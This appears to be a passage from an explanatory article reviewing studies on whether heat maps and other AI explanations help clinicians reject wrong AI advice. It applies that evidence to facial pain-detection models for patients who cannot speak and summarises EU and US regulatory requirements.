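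The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to discount the prediction, but accuracy still fell sharply.

Explanations could still offer moderate protection, since the trial's 95 percent confidence interval for their benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the harm.

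### Did the clinicians just ignore the maps?

One possible reason for such results is that busy clinicians don't look at explanations. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, recorded which explanations their participants opened. They asked 92 radiologists to rate each breast in 15 mammography examinations. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were deliberately wrong. Some radiologists could open a heat map, some could also open a chart of case attributes, and a control group had only the suggestions.

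The radiologists opened the heat map in 83 percent of the cases where they had one, usually before they looked at the suggestion. Even so, they were right 78 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28 percent when it was wrong. The groups with and without explanations did not differ significantly, but each of the seven groups was small, so the study could have missed a modest effect. A senior radiologist drew the heat maps by hand, so the experiment tested how people respond to a plausible map rather than to the output of a real method.

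Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used real Grad-CAM maps and a model that performed badly on hospital images, getting only 12 of the study's 21 examinations right. The 94 participants, 54 of them students, looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand, first alone, then with the heat map, then with the model's diagnosis and its confidence. The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong and, among students, when the X-ray did show an abnormality. Their trust fell during the study, so the participants noticed something was wrong with the model, but this didn't protect them in the cases where it failed.

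Maps can help people with less specialist training, at least when the advice is correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians correct advice, with or without marks on the X-ray. The marks improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine physicians by 5.66 percent. Radiologists improved by 3.41 percent, which was not statistically significant. Nurses rarely have training in facial coding, so they may be more like the non-radiologists. But the experiment included no wrong advice, so the marks could simply have made physicians more willing to accept any advice that came with them.

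Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

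Clinicians' own knowledge of the case may be what protects them from unsafe AI recommendations. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians in a simulated intensive care unit stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones. They also looked longer at the unsafe recommendations, but paid no more visual attention to the explanations that came with them.

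### What the reviews found

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The table shows the results for studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
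| Decisions or accuracy | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong outputs | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The median study behind the encouraging result in the second row had only ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated just eight studies as having a low risk of bias. The better studies of heat maps were less positive. In one by Jin and colleagues (2024), 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with AI predictions, and to 88.5 percent with both predictions and heat maps, but the gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. When the explanations prompted a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31 percent of the time. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) found that more detailed explanations made 28 clinicians less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer.

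Studies in real clinical work have had conflicting results. Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians a model with Grad-CAM maps during routine care, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a significant improvement across three centres when clinicians used an explainable system to grade narrowed neck arteries.

Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that nearly all kinds of explanation change how much weight clinicians give AI advice, but don't necessarily help clinicians tell good advice from bad. This conclusion fits the trials better than the claim that explanations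 have no effect.

Clinicians' opinions are a poor substitute for such measurements. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they understood an explanation better than they did.

### What carries over from X-rays to pain video

None of the 51 studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues used pain video. The closest, by Sümer and colleagues (2025), used photographs of faces. In it, 31 clinical geneticists evaluated a tool that suggests genetic syndromes from a person's face. They were satisfied with the tool's maps and found them useful, but this doesn't show whether a map helps a nurse reject a wrong pain estimate.

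Clinicians probably also tend to follow wrong advice from pain classifiers, since this tendency appears in several professions and with several kinds of image. It is harder to predict whether relevance maps would reduce it. On an X-ray, the location of the relevance can expose a clear error, such as a pneumonia prediction based on the shoulder bone. A video cropped to the face offers fewer such clues, because the mouth and eyes are likely to be bright on the map whether the model is right or wrong.

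Feedback is also scarcer in pain assessment than in radiology. A radiologist may learn from a later scan or operation that a reading was wrong, but a nurse caring for someone unable to speak may never find out whether a pain estimate was correct, and so has less chance to learn when the model fails.

Nurses, however, have information that the participants in most X-ray experiments lacked. They may know that moving the left leg hurts the patient, or that the patient always rests with closed eyes. A bright patch over the eyes could remind them of that habit.

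A trial using existing video could settle much of this. Researchers would show nurses the same clips and classifier outputs, including wrong outputs at a realistic rate, and randomly assign the nurses to see no map, the clip's own map or a map from another clip. If the map from another clip raised acceptance of the outputs as much as the clip's own map did, the nurses would be responding to the presence of a map rather than its content.

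### The dispute over explanation and validation

Many developers and clinicians hold that hospitals won't and shouldn't adopt a model nobody can understand. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88 percent agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* describes a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, who were more inclined to use AI if they found its results comprehensible.

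Their case also rests on safety. A nurse who gives a strong painkiller is responsible for that decision, and it seems unfair to hold someone responsible for acting on a number they can't question. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports a widespread concern that people will treat an opaque system as an authority and follow it against their own judgement, especially under time pressure. Good average accuracy doesn't remove the problem, because a model that is right for 90 percent of patients may still be wrong for the patient being treated.

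Explanations do sometimes expose errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, one type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions, and their confidence fell when it revealed a mistake. The scoping review that found mixed effects on performance also cites two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust.

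Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued the opposite in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They hold that current methods can't justify trust in a single prediction. A heat map on a chest X-ray, like one on a face, shows which areas influenced the prediction but not which features in those areas mattered. People tend to assume that the model used the features they would have used themselves, so the map can reassure them even when the model relied on something else.

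Ghassemi and colleagues would rely instead on thorough validation, including tests on patients from other places. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials had shown that it was safe and effective. They still think explanations are useful for finding faults in a model, but not for reassuring a doctor about an individual patient.

Results since 2021 mostly support the criticism of heat maps. In Wagner and Schlippe's survey, half of the physicians who wanted explanations trusted false diagnoses that came with them. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) adds that heat maps can raise users' confidence even when the maps don't reflect how the model works.

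The comparison with paracetamol is imperfect, though, because a tablet has the same contents in every hospital, while a pain model may be used with a new camera, different lighting or patients unlike those in the validation study. Validation can also miss a shortcut that appears in both the training data and the test recordings. Relevance maps helped Prajod and colleagues form a hypothesis about closed eyes that they would not have formed from accuracy figures alone.

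Ud Din and colleagues argue instead that the problem is heat maps, not explanation in general. They found better results for explanations that compare the patient's image with other examples or describe it in medical terms. These results are promising, but the evidence is limited. The strongest study they cite for comparisons, by Mertes and colleagues (2022), had 118 participants without medical expertise. Two studies that found better decisions had 10 and 16 clinicians.

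According to *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, health workers want to know which features mattered for a particular output, how certain the output is, and what happened in similar cases. Developers could provide each of these in ways other than a heat map.

### Other displays for one patient

A hypothetical patient, a woman of 84 with advanced dementia, is recovering from a hip operation and can't report pain. She usually rests with her eyes closed. As a nurse turns her, she lowers her brow (level B, 2 points) and tightens her eyelids (level C, 3 points). With 1 point for closed eyes, her PSPI is 6, and the model outputs "pain". Her hip may hurt, or the lamp above the bed may be shining in her face.

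| Display | What the nurse might see | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance map | Bright patches on the eyes and brow | It could look the same for the hip and the lamp |
| Action units | Lowered brow, tightened eyelids, closed eyes | The software may mistake wrinkles for a lowered brow |
| Contrast with disgust | Closed eyes and no wrinkled nose, so pain rather than disgust | It doesn't rule out the lamp |
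| Counterfactual face | The same face with open eyes, classed as "no pain" | The nurse may dismiss real pain because her eyes are always closed |
| Uncertainty | Pain, 70 percent | The figure may be wrong for patients unlike those in the training data |
| Accuracy for similar patients | Correct for 26 of 40 women over 80 with dementia | It gives no information about this clip |

**Action units.** A list of facial movements has an advantage over a heat map because the nurse can check each item by looking at the patient. PainChek, an app sold as a medical device in several countries, uses this approach. Its software analyses a short video for facial movements, and a carer completes a checklist that includes the person's voice, behaviour and body movements. In this example, the nurse might notice while completing the checklist that the woman groans only when someone moves her leg, which would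 suggest that the pain is in her hip.

The list of action units explains the pain score only if the software calculates the score from it. If a developer runs a separate action-unit detector beside a transformer, the list describes the face, not what the transformer used. The list could be accurate even if the transformer relied on head movement.

**Contrastive examples.** *Explaining with Attribute-based and Relational Near Misses* (Finzel, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) explains a pain clip by comparing it with the most similar disgust clip, called a near miss. One of its similarity measures is the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two clips share divided by the number that occur in either.

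In a simplified version, the woman's clip has AU4, AU7 and AU43. A disgust clip with AU4, AU7 and AU9 shares two of the four units that occur in either clip, so the index is 0.5. A disgust clip with only AU9 and AU10 shares none, so the index is 0. The first disgust clip is the near miss, and the explanation it gives is short because the woman's clip differs from it only in having closed eyes and no wrinkled nose. The second would give a list of five differences. Finzel and colleagues also found that near misses produced shorter explanations.

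Finzel and colleagues also use the timing of movements, and one of their rules classes a clip as pain if a lowered brow overlaps with closed eyes in a particular way. That could help separate pain from disgust, but a woman resting with her eyes closed and frowning at a lamp might satisfy such a rule too. They made explanations only for clips their system had classified correctly and had not yet tested them with people, so their work can't show whether the contrasts would help a nurse catch an error.

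**Counterfactual faces.** An image generator can search for a small change to the face that would switch the output to "no pain". If opening the eyes is enough, the nurse learns that the model responded to closed eyes and not just to something near them, which a heat map can't show. This could expose a false alarm. But if the woman is in pain, the nurse might reject a correct output because the model reached it for a poor reason.

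A generator that edits the face to open the eyes may also relax the brow slightly, and the nurse would then attribute the changed output to the wrong feature. Several small edits may each switch the output, and showing only one hides the others. In the experiment by Mertes and colleagues, people understood counterfactual images better than LIME or LRP maps and were more satisfied with the images, but Ud Din and colleagues do not report that people became better at rejecting wrong outputs.

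A classifier can also show clinicians how confident it is. A confidence of 70 percent should mean that about 70 of every 100 clips given that score show pain. A developer can check this on test data, but the result may not hold for an elderly patient if the data came from healthy volunteers. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* found that showing a heat map together with the algorithm's certainty raised radiologists' accuracy by 2.8 percent, while a heat map alone did not improve it. The study had only four readers, so this is only weak evidence that the certainty was the useful part.

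A system can also withhold its output when it is uncertain. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians, who treated patients in written cases of respiratory failure. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, a more accurate selection than any real system could make.

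| Where the AI was wrong or withheld its prediction | Correct treatment decisions | Patients who needed a treatment but didn't get it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 62% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians still missed more necessary treatments than they did without AI. The increase in missed treatments was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had, although this comparison was exploratory. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had confirmed that it didn't mean this. For pain, the equivalent mistake would be to assume that a blank screen means the patient is comfortable. A display should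 therefore show that the system can't assess the clip and prompt the nurse to do so.

**Accuracy for similar patients.** This display shows clinicians how often the model was correct in validation for patients similar to theirs. If it was correct for 26 of 40 such patients, its accuracy was 65 percent, but with so few patients the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 78 percent. The developer also has to decide who counts as similar. Age and dementia are easy to record, but for a model that reacts to closed eyes, the patient's usual resting face may matter more.

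A single accuracy figure is also easy to misread as the chance that a "pain" output is correct, which is the number the nurse needs. Suppose the model correctly classifies 70 percent of similar patients in pain and 70 percent of those not in pain, and that 20 of every 100 are in pain when it checks them. It will flag 14 patients who are in pain and 24 who aren't, so a "pain" output will be correct only 37 percent of the time.

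It's unclear how nurses would respond to such a number. A figure of 37 percent might prompt a nurse to examine the patient, or to ignore the alarm. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes experiments on whether information about an AI's errors makes people less likely to copy them, but the diagnostic task and diseases were fictitious.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act does not class pain as an emotion. Recital 18, which guides how courts and regulators interpret the Act, lists emotions such as happiness, anger and disgust, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Analysing faces to detect pain therefore does not in itself make a model an emotion recognition system. If the model were also used to infer that a patient felt disgust, the rules on emotion recognition could apply.

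A pain model still counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess before sale. Article 13 then requires the developer to make the system clear enough for users to interpret its output, and to provide instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it.

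The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028, so developers need to check the current text for the date.

In the United States, some software for clinicians is exempt from device regulation if its users can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not apply to software that analyses medical images, and this exclusion probably covers a model that estimates pain from video of a patient. In 2024, the Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding transparency principles for devices that use machine learning, which encourage developers to describe a device's performance, its limitations and, where possible, the logic behind its output. Draft guidance from January 2025, also non-binding, recommends reporting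 performance for different groups of patients.

None of these texts requires a heat map. The AI Act mentions tools for interpreting outputs but doesn't prescribe a type. It requires accuracy figures and information about known risks, which a heat map alone would not provide.
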